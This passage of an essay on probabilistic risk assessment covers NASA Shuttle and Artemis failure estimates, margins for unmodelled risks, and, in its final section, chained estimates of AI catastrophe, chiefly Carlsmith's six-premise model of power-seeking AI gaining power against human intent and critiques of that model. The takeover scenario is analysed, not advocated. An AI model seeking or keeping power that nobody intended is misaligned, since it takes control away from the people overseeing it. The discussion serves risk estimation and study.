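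NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead of PRA. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how engineers examined the hardware part by part and worked out the worst effect each failure could have. Parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle or end its mission went on a critical items list. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so each needed a waiver with a written justification. The council's committee found that little effort in the reviews went into creative ways of eliminating the failures.

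The list ranks parts by the consequences of failure, without accounting for how likely failure is. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that a critical part that almost never fails may be less dangerous than a set of backups that often fail together. After Challenger, NASA reviewed the list, which grew from 2,369 to 4,686 items. Two pilot PRAs then showed that a few items accounted for most of the risk and that NASA's earlier analyses had missed several important ways the Shuttle could fail.

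### Calculations with the inputs chosen in advance

NASA still needed some failure estimates before Challenger because it planned to launch spacecraft carrying plutonium, and these launches required a PRA. Jones counts three such studies. In one, a contractor identified the boosters as the greatest risk, with a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA, which was paying for the study, decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead. Air Force reviewers complained that the contractor had gathered data and then disregarded them, "apparently per sponsor direction". From the record of similar rockets, the reviewers estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

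Jones does not name the contractor, but the study was very probably an early analysis by Wiggins, because a chart in Benjamin and colleagues gives a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for that analysis. The chart also shows an early analysis by Weatherwax, which put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 35.

This change alone turned the boosters from the largest part of the total risk into a negligible one. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe the same problem in the early studies generally. NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and the experts estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without formally analyzing the system. The studies then estimated the total risk at around one in several thousand.

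That appears to be the source of another figure attributed to NASA. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's director of shuttle operations, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996) that NASA had estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000 before Challenger. This is ten times the figure Feynman heard from management, but about 150 times lower than the whole program's loss rate.

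### The estimates after Challenger

NASA's next PRA was for Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter launched from a Shuttle in 1989. The study covered only the ascent and focused on accidents that could threaten the plutonium. Its median estimate was 1 in 78 per flight. The Shuttle never again broke up during ascent in its remaining 110 flights. At a risk of 1 in 78, the chance of such a record was about 24 percent, so the estimate may have been somewhat high but is not unreasonable.

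NASA's *Probabilistic risk assessment of the space shuttle* (1995) was the first attempt to cover all phases of a flight. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give its result as a range from 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. The chart in Benjamin and colleagues dates a PRA result of 1 in 131 to 1985, but this must be the 1995 study, because the geometric mean of the range's endpoints is 1 in 132 and no study before Challenger fits the description.

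O'Connor gave another figure for 1995, 1 in 248. He described it as an update of the 1 in 78 estimate, so it probably covers only the ascent. That would explain why it is so much lower than 1 in 131.

In 1998, a further PRA of limited scope put the risk at 1 in 234. NASA was developing its own PRA software at the time, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon reported in 2001 that the software still did not properly treat common-cause failures or external events.

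The last generation of PRAs was much more thorough. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, put the average risk at 1 in 85, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others had contributed to the model, and outside specialists had reviewed its methods. It covered the flight from liftoff until the wheels stopped, but left out spacewalks, hazards from the cargo and most work on the ground. A version presented in 2006 had given 1 in 67. Hamlin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to changes that NASA made after Columbia, such as inspecting and repairing the heat shield in orbit. (The chart in Benjamin and colleagues gives a range of 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 for the full PRA, presumably from other versions.)

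The largest contributions in the 2009 model were these:

| Cause of loss | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| Micrometeoroids and orbital debris | 1 in 277 |
| Main engine failure | 1 in 652 |
| Debris striking the heat shield during ascent | 1 in 840 |
| Crew error during entry | 1 in 1,220 |
| Solid rocket motor failure | 1 in 1,530 |

The engine figure is about half what Marshall's engineers had told Feynman and 150 times what management had claimed. NASA had since improved the engines, so the Marshall estimate may have been about right in 1986. The figure for the solid rocket motors is lower than Feynman thought attainable. Flight experience cannot confirm it, because 110 flights without a booster failure show only that the risk is below about 1 in 37.

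Comparing each estimate with the flights to which it applied gives the following results:

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Flights | Expected losses | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | All 135 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | All 135 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 2 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | All 135 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 1995 PRA | 1 in 131 | 110 after Challenger | 0.8 | 1 |
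| 1998 PRA | 1 in 234 | 110 after Challenger | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2009 PRA | 1 in 85 | 22 after Columbia | 0.3 | 0 |

If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in 1.1 million. For the Wiggins range, it would have been between one in 11,000 and one in 120. The record does not contradict any of the other estimates. Even at a risk of 1 in 234 per flight, there was a 38 percent chance of at least one loss in 110 flights, and at Weatherwax's 1 in 35, there was a 26 percent chance of two or fewer losses in 135 flights.

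Hamlin and colleagues point out that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts already knew about both accidents and had used flight data to set some of the failure rates. The 1 in 65 figure is also an average over 28 years, during which the vehicle changed a great deal.

### How dangerous the early flights were

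Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the full PRA and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at earlier points in the program. The risk was near 1 in 10 for the early flights and did not improve appreciably over the first 25. It fell almost tenfold over the whole program, in steps that mostly followed the two accidents, when NASA learned what the main dangers were and dealt with them. In reliability studies, by contrast, a new vehicle is often modeled as getting a little safer with every flight.

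Two estimates of the risk on the Shuttle's first flight are in circulation, 1 in 9 and 1 in 12. The 1 in 9 comes from press coverage of an internal NASA study in February 2011. According to collectSPACE (2011), a space history website, it covers the first nine flights together, and the figure for the next 16 is 1 in 10. Orr (2015), in an analysis of errors in the Shuttle's flight software, cites Hamlin's published paper for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the same number from Hamlin's results, so 1 in 12 is the better figure for that flight. The estimated risk then rose to 1 in 10, probably because the model counts ejection seats as reducing the risk, and the crew could use them only on the first four flights.

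If Hamlin's early estimate of 1 in 10 per flight is right, NASA was lucky before 1986, because the chance of 24 successes in a row was only 8 percent. At that rate, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.5, more than the two that occurred in the whole program. Adding the other 110 flights at the late risk of 1 in 85 raises the expected number to 3.8 and makes the chance of two losses or fewer about 26 percent. Using Hamlin's figures throughout would make that chance lower, because the calculated risk was well above 1 in 85 for much of that time. The early Shuttle may therefore have been somewhat safer than Hamlin calculated, though two accidents are too few to tell. It was certainly far less safe than the Boeing 747, to which NASA compared it in 1981, according to the Los Angeles Times.

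Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent and that other improvements followed. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank in the late 1990s, more debris hit the orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. Analysts produced the most favorable post-Challenger PRA result for a whole flight, 1 in 234, at about the time of this increase.

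### How much of the error came from PRA

NASA management's failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 did not come from a fault tree, so its error is not evidence against fault trees. The estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500 compared with the whole flight record, and by about 10,000 if Hamlin's figure for the early flights is right. People such as Ullian, who used the history of similar rockets, came much closer with very simple arithmetic.

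The Wiggins range is a fairer basis for criticizing PRA because it came from a formal study. The method did not prevent the customer from replacing the most important input. But because the replacement was documented, the Air Force reviewers could find it and object, whereas an engineering judgment gives reviewers much less to check.

After Challenger, NASA's PRAs were far more realistic, but most of their failure estimates were probably still too low at the time. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding compare these estimates with the retrospective and find them many times too low. They blame models that concentrate on hardware and leave out human causes. Two of them had studied more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, in which human mistakes, such as inadequate testing,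 were much more common root causes than faulty parts.

The estimates were also low because they omitted some physical causes of failure. To save money, the 1995 study assumed that a number of components added negligible risk. It also left out micrometeoroid damage to anything except the heat-shield tiles. In the 2009 model, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest single danger, with a risk of 1 in 277, almost as high as the total risk of 1 in 234 calculated in 1998. Cross and Vesely argue in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that PRAs underestimate the risk of a new rocket's first flights because they usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its early faults.

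PRA did identify one serious danger well before it destroyed a Shuttle. In the early 1990s, NASA commissioned a study of the black tiles that protected the orbiter's underside during reentry. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the tiles accounted for about 10 percent of the total risk, and that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of that share. Only two tiles had failed in flight by then, one of them after being struck by debris that was probably insulation from the external tank. Marshall managed the tank and the Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, so someone reviewing either system alone could easily miss the connection.

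Paté-Cornell and Dillon used this example in 2001 to argue that analysts must look at the whole vehicle. Two years later, foam from the tank broke a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing. The foam hit a carbon panel, not a tile, so the study had not predicted the exact accident. But NASA had known for about a decade that tank debris could damage the heat shield and that such damage could destroy a Shuttle.

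## Adding a margin for what the model misses

NASA routinely adds reserves to its estimates of a spacecraft's cost, schedule and mass, because its engineers expect surprises. Benjamin and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that its policies did not require any reserve on the calculated chance of losing the crew. Comparing an unadjusted PRA result with a safety limit amounts to assuming that everything missing from the model is negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the Shuttle's record. Analysts can't calculate a risk that nobody has thought of, but they can adjust the total estimate to allow for such risks. They can multiply it by a factor taken from past programs, start from the failure record of similar systems when they were new, or allow for the chance that the whole argument behind the estimate is wrong.

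### A multiplier from past programs

Benjamin and colleagues split a system's true risk into two parts. The first is known risks, which a PRA includes at about the right probability. The second is risks that nobody has thought of (unknown) or that engineers have thought of but wrongly consider unlikely (underappreciated). Both Shuttle accidents count as underappreciated, since engineers knew beforehand that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter.

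For the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues started from Hamlin's retrospective risk estimates, which draw on both accidents. They replaced the early probabilities of a solid rocket motor failure and a debris strike with the much lower values from the end of the program, as though neither accident had happened. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, Hamlin's estimate of the full risk was about 1 in 10, about five times the reduced estimate, so a detailed PRA in January 1986 would have given about 1 in 50. By the 87th flight the ratio had fallen to about three.

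Few of the older rockets had a PRA, so the researchers used their launch records. Atlas failed ten times in its first 19 flights, an initial failure rate of 53 percent. The researchers estimated the known risk from the later record, apparently by extending the slow decline in a mature rocket's failure rate back to its first flight. For the Soviet Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, the curve for all risks starts at 0.72 and the curve for known risks at 0.073, a ratio of about 10. The ratio was about 3 for Atlas and about 1 for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.

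Reactor core-melt accidents have occurred 4 to 10 times as often as the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years. The lower figure is based on three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The higher figure is based on only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Benjamin and colleagues used these ratios to draw up a table of margins for systems that have not yet operated. A margin of 4 means adding four times the known risk, which makes the total five times the PRA result.

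| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Kind of system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with a failure rate that has leveled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety | Atlas, first 75 flights |
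| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but with safety first | The Shuttle, if NASA had put safety first |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure and technology well beyond the builders' experience, with safety clearly second | Soyuz, first 75 flights |

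The table's six rows rest on thin evidence. Each row except the first depends on a single launch system, and one of those describes a Shuttle program that never existed. Delta's ratio of 1 implies a margin of zero, but the table lists about 1. The researchers cite reactors to support the figure of 4 but call that evidence anecdotal. It includes Chernobyl, whose reactor type had no PRA at the time.

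Hindsight can make the ratios too low or too high. The Shuttle calculation removes only the two dangers that destroyed a vehicle and keeps everything else NASA learned over 30 years. A real PRA in 1986 would have missed more than that, so the true ratio could have been above five. But Hamlin's figure for the early flights may be somewhat too high, which would inflate the ratio. For the rockets, "known" risk means the risk that remained once the early failures had stopped, regardless of what engineers knew at the time. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods give significantly different initial failure rates from the same launches, some higher and some lower.

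Failure rates fell by a factor of 12 as hydromechanical devices matured, and by a factor of 6 for Army helicopters, missiles and radar. Assuming that better technology explained a factor of two in each case leaves ratios of 6 and 3. NASA's budgets show a similar pattern. After adjusting for inflation, Apollo cost about three times its first estimate and the Shuttle 4.6 times. Overoptimism and schedule pressure could plausibly distort estimates of both cost and failure probability, but a cost overrun can also come from a change of plan, which has no counterpart in a failure probability.

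The table's multipliers are too small to correct some of the worst underestimates described earlier. Multiplying NASA management's 1 in 100,000 by ten, the most the table allows, gives 1 in 10,000, which is still about 150 times lower than the Shuttle's loss rate. Boeing's estimate for the 787's battery was at least 120 times too low, so a factor of ten would have left it at least 12 times too low. The table assumes a thorough PRA, and neither figure came from one. A multiplier of five or ten can correct a careful calculation for omissions of the usual size, but it does little for a figure based only on opinion or on data from a different use of the same part.

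### The record of first flights

Cross and Vesely avoid this problem by first estimating how often new rockets fail, without using the PRA. They counted the first two flights of every new or substantially modified rocket in American launches since 1980 by organizations that had already succeeded at least five times. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

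A more complicated rocket has more that can go wrong, so Cross and Vesely also worked out failure rates for separate parts. Upper-stage engines, for example, had failed 3 times in 148 uses on early flights. They applied the rates to an imaginary rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuel engines and two solid boosters:

| Part | Chance of failure on the first flight |
|---|---|
| Two upper-stage engines | 4.0% |
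| Three first-stage engines | 2.9% |
| Separation of the nose fairing | 2.0% |
| Engine steering | 1.4% |
| Separation of the stages | 1.4% |
| Avionics | 1.3% |
| Two solid boosters | 1.2% |
| Any of these | 13.4%, or 1 in 7.5 |

This is an OR gate, as in any fault tree, but the inputs come from flights of new rockets, so they include part failures caused by design mistakes, bad installation and anything else, foreseen or not.

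The estimate then falls with each success, to 1 in 14 after one flight without a failure and 1 in 75 after ten. Cross and Vesely let a careful program claim some of this improvement before the first launch. If the boosters and upper-stage engines have flown on other rockets, an analyst might credit them with five successful flights. Together with similar credit for their steering, this lowers the total from 13.4 percent to about 9 percent. A program that found and fixed every hidden defect on the ground could claim credit for all ten flights. The amount of credit is a matter of judgment and can change the estimate tenfold, so an optimistic manager could greatly understate the risk.

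The Shuttle gives a rough test. Hamlin's retrospective estimate for its first flight is 1 in 12, close to Cross and Vesely's average of 1 in 10, though Hamlin counts lost crews and Cross and Vesely count failed missions. The later flights fit much less well. Ten successes would have reduced the imaginary rocket's risk to 1 in 75, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk was still near 1 in 10 after more than 20. A successful flight makes the next one safer only if engineers find what nearly went wrong and fix it, but NASA was treating eroded O-rings as acceptable.

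Benjamin and colleagues found that the failure rate of the rockets they studied halved about every 40 flights, whereas in Cross and Vesely's table it nearly halves after one flight. The rates differ partly because the table assumes a run of successes, and partly because its data come from experienced builders, often flying a new version of an old rocket.

The choice of comparison group matters even for a rocket's first launch. Benjamin and colleagues list 19 rocket families from several countries, going back to 1957, of which five failed on their debut, or about 1 in 4. John Honeycutt, who chaired the management team for NASA's Artemis II mission, told reporters in 2026 that new rockets had succeeded on their first flight about half the time. An analyst could therefore put a new rocket's risk of failing on its first flight at 1 in 2, 1 in 4 or 1 in 10, depending on which rockets they consider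 similar. This fivefold range is far narrower than the thousandfold disagreement over the Shuttle's risk before Challenger.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some systems have no predecessors to count, and some calculated risks are so small that multiplying them by ten makes no practical difference. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for such cases. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

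P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the answer would still be one in a million.

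Cross and Vesely combine a PRA with the launch record by a formula of the same shape:

p = (1 − f) × PRA estimate + f × early-flight estimate

where f is 1 for a completely new design and falls toward 0 as it matures. With a PRA estimate of 1 in 500, an early-flight estimate of 1 in 10 and an f of 0.12, the result is 1 in 73. Even a small weight on the record overwhelms the PRA.

Ord and colleagues used retracted papers as a guide to how often scientific arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never lead to a retraction, so they treat this as a lower bound. They also split the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular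 problem, and a mistake in the calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Mistakes in calculation are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 percent of statistical results. Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable for risk analysts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the fear that a particle collider could create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake is at least 10<sup>37</sup> times larger, so a probability that small can only be an estimate that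 assumes the physics is right.

Doubt about the argument raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. (An extremely high estimate would fall for the same reason.) With a moderate estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Nobody can ever rule out a flaw, but Ord and colleagues answer that this doesn't make the exercise hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As in the two-pump calculation, this holds only if the flaws are independent. If a flaw in one argument means a 10 percent chance of a flaw in the other, because the analysts had the same training or used the same data, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

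### Choosing the risk if the argument fails

The hardest number to choose is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. With a report's estimate of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it determines the answer almost completely:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
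| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

A sensible choice is whatever risk one would have assumed without the report. For engineered systems, that usually means the record of similar ones. Take a new reactor with a calculated core damage frequency of one in a million per reactor-year. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the PRA is badly wrong, in which case the reactor is as dangerous as the historical average of one accident in 5,000 reactor-years:

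0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.000021

or about one in 48,000. With only a 1 percent chance of a bad flaw, it is one in 330,000. New designs include lessons from past accidents, so the historical average may be too pessimistic even if the PRA is worthless.

The two inputs must also use the same meaning of "flawed". An analyst who uses the 11 percent error rate from *Nature* should pair it with a fairly low risk, because most errors in published papers are small and would barely change the conclusion. A rounding error, for example, is no reason to discard everything the analysis shows about the reactor. The historical average goes with a much rarer kind of flaw, one that makes the calculation useless. Nobody has measured how often PRAs fail that badly, and the rate can't be inferred from failures in the engineering record, because people investigate the estimates that went wrong.

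Reactor shutdown systems give some idea of how the method would have worked. In the 1970s, vendors put the chance of a failed shutdown at one in a million per demand or lower, while Epler had estimated about one in 1,000. Someone who gave the vendors a 90 percent chance of being right and Epler a 10 percent chance would have expected about one failure in 10,000 demands. Salem's first failure came after roughly 5,400 demands. The 90 percent figure was chosen in hindsight, but even 99 percent would have given an estimate of one in 91,000, far closer to the record than the vendors' estimate.

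When an event has no precedent, the last number in the formula has to come from judgment, and the overall risk estimate is no more reliable than that judgment. The formula still shows that the original estimate of one in a billion cannot settle the question. Whether the correction is worth making depends on the stakes. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, while the same extra chance of a house fire makes little difference.

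### Artemis

NASA's outside safety panel called in 2014 for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the minimum acceptable level of safety, particularly for early flights of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule, according to Benjamin and colleagues. The margin table comes from work for the second volume of the agency's System Safety Handbook, which NASA (2014) published that November. In this scheme, a safety threshold is the highest acceptable risk from all causes, including unknown ones, when a system first operates. The PRA result therefore has to be lower:

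highest acceptable PRA result = threshold ÷ (1 + margin)

These two vehicles now carry astronauts in the Artemis moon program. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that NASA put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125 before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. In March 2026, after reviewing the readiness of Artemis II, the first crewed flight, NASA declined to give a number. Honeycutt said the risk was probably not 1 in 2, and probably not 1 in 50 either, which is the failure rate he would expect on the second or third launch of a program that flies regularly. He said of the usual calculations, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean".

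*How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA's models rank micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest danger in human spaceflight, but that Honeycutt had doubts because the last two disasters both began during the climb to orbit. Two accidents cannot show that the ranking is wrong, but they are a fair reason to wonder whether the models capture launch dangers as fully as those in orbit.

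The mission went ahead in 2026. In Dobrijevic (2026), *'Cabin leak suspected'*, one of its astronauts, Victor Glover, later described a warning of a suspected cabin leak that came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The rocket has succeeded in both of its flights so far, but that record alone shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below 78 percent.

NASA does have numerical limits for the later missions that will land on the moon. In March 2026 its inspector general gave them as a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, which leaves 1 in 120 for launch, the journey and the return. 1517's *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* quotes the inspector general calling these figures a "loss of crew threshold", though Wall presents them as estimates of the risk. For comparison, the limit for a 210-day commercial flight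 to the space station is 1 in 200, and the inspector general put the risk on the Apollo missions at 1 in 10.

If the 1 in 30 is meant to cover every cause, a margin of 4 would require a PRA result of 1 in 150 or better, and a margin of 9 would require 1 in 300. The landers at least partly fit the lower rows of the table. SpaceX's lander needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights to refuel it in Earth orbit. Nobody has attempted refueling on that scale, and NASA is pressing for a landing in 2028.

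### What a multiplier can hide

A margin of 4 does not show where the missing risk is. The inspector general's report identified specific hazards, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. An elevator would carry astronauts between the lunar surface and the cabin of SpaceX's lander, about 115 feet up, and if it stuck they would have no other way back in. Slopes near the moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA's limit for lander tilt is 8 degrees. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* also lists gaps in testing and in the study of how a crew might survive an accident. Engineers can work on each of these problems. A larger margin might persuade managers to delay a launch, but it would not give astronauts a backup for the elevator.

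A multiplier can even lead engineers to choose the wrong repair. Suppose the known risk is 1 in 100 and the margin for risks outside the model is four times that, for a total of 1 in 20. Engineers then halve the known risk by replacing a valve. The multiplier now gives a total of 1 in 40, but the new valve has not reduced the risks outside the model, so the true total is about 1 in 22. Benjamin and colleagues chose a ratio because many repairs also reduce risks other than the one they target. For example, the inspections that NASA introduced after Columbia to look for foam damage could also find damage from micrometeoroids. The researchers accept that this reasoning fails when a repair is narrow.

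Some engineers would rather look for the causes than add a margin. Williams and colleagues score a program on a dozen kinds of human failing that recur in past accidents, such as too little testing of the complete system. The scores give a probability of failure and show managers where to concentrate. In a trial on the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, the method predicted a failure rate of 4.5 percent, against an actual 6.7 percent. However, the scores for individual causes had significant disparities, which weakens the case for using the method to decide what needs fixing. Mistry, a NASA intern, argues in the 2026 paper *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight* that Artemis should formally manage the assumptions behind its safety case, because organizations come to believe their assumptions are better proven than they are.

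A list of assumptions would have helped with the O-rings and the foam, because engineers already knew about them. It helps less with a hazard like the frazil ice at Wolf Creek, which someone has to think of before they can list it. The margin is for hazards that people still miss after looking for them, and its size should depend on how new the system is and how hard people have looked.

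## Multiplying the stages of an AI catastrophe

Some well-known estimates of the danger from advanced AI have the same form as an accident sequence in an event tree. The author lists the stages that lead to disaster, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Reactor vendors estimated the probability of failed shutdowns in much the same way, and their answers were probably hundreds of times too low. Chained estimates of AI risk may be too low as well, depending on how the author chose the stage probabilities and whether a catastrophe requires every stage to go wrong or only one.

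### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced one of the most discussed of these estimates while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that accurately model what gaining power over people would achieve. Such a system is "power-seeking" if it tries to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended, because something is wrong with its objectives.

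| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
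| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. The estimate leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the stages, such as raising the two 40 percent figures to 56 percent, would be enough to double the estimate.

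Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low-end and high-end values for the premises give overall probabilities from about 0.1 to about 40 percent. Carlsmith's central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent, depending on mood and on which considerations seem important at the time.

### The charge that such products are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, considers this style of reasoning a mistake. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gives three reasons why the product tends to come out too low:

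- People do not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplied to about 2 percent. Trump survived the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets by then gave 74 percent, and Trump won the nomination. Anyone who imagined Trump surviving until March should have expected him to be a much stronger candidate than Silver had in mind in August.

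This example illustrates weak conditioning well, but it is one forecast, and Yudkowsky picked it because it was failing. Most candidates with long odds do lose, and Yudkowsky gives no count of chained forecasts that turned out well. Some experienced forecasters defend the method. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalls that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Another forecaster, in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, says that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that working through the stages corrects this, although that forecaster's longest chain had four stages rather than six.

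Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's argument and had listed similar biases in the report. Carlsmith agreed that the product is a lower bound because it omits some routes to catastrophe, but wrote that catastrophes in which one of the premises is false probably make up no more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If so, including them would at most double the estimate.

Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises to see whether the number of stages was lowering the estimate. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, almost the same as before. This check is weak because he chose both sets of numbers and was trying to keep them consistent.

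The preference for middling numbers can also push an estimate up. Someone who never goes below 50 percent for a stage cannot get below about 1.6 percent with six stages, even if the true probability is one in a million. The bias lowers estimates for likely events and can raise them for very unlikely ones, so one can conclude from it that an estimate is too low only if one already thinks the outcome is fairly probable.

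Weak conditioning is the most serious of the three problems for Carlsmith's estimate, as recent progress in AI illustrates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. If a reader now takes Carlsmith's first premise as certain and leaves the probabilities of the other five unchanged, the estimate becomes 7.9 percent. But those probabilities should probably change, because if such systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control them, and there will be more years left in which something can go wrong.

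### The same dependence in both directions

Suppose that a catastrophe needs six stages, each with a probability of 60 percent. If they are independent, the chance of all six is

0.6<sup>6</sup> = 0.047

or 4.7 percent. Now suppose that the stages share a condition that nobody can observe yet, such as how fast AI improves once it helps with its own development. If progress is fast, every stage has a probability of 90 percent, and if it is slow, 30 percent. The two are equally likely, so each stage still averages 60 percent. But the chance of all six is now

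½ × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.3<sup>6</sup> = 0.266

or about 27 percent, nearly six times higher. This is the calculation for two pumps of the same unknown make, with more stages and much larger probabilities.

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer if each one is conditioned on the earlier stages having happened. The first stage has a probability of 60 percent. Once it has happened, fast progress is more likely, and the probability of the next stage rises to 75 percent. The remaining four are 84, 88, 89 and 90 percent, and all six multiply to 27 percent. Using 60 percent for every stage ignores this dependence and underestimates the overall probability.

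Now turn the example around, so that six things must all go right for humanity to be safe. The arithmetic is identical, but 4.7 percent and 27 percent are now chances of safety. An author who ignores the shared condition puts the risk at 95 percent when it is really 73 percent. The effect grows with the strength of the shared condition:

| Probability of each stage | Risk if a catastrophe needs all six | Risk if safety needs all six |
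|---|---|---|
| 60% in every case | 4.7% | 95% |
| 70% or 50% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 80% or 40% | 13% | 87% |
| 90% or 30% | 27% | 73% |

Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk when the AND gate represents the conditions for catastrophe, and overestimates it when the gate represents the conditions for safety. The proportional error is much larger in the first case, though both errors are small if the shared condition is mild.

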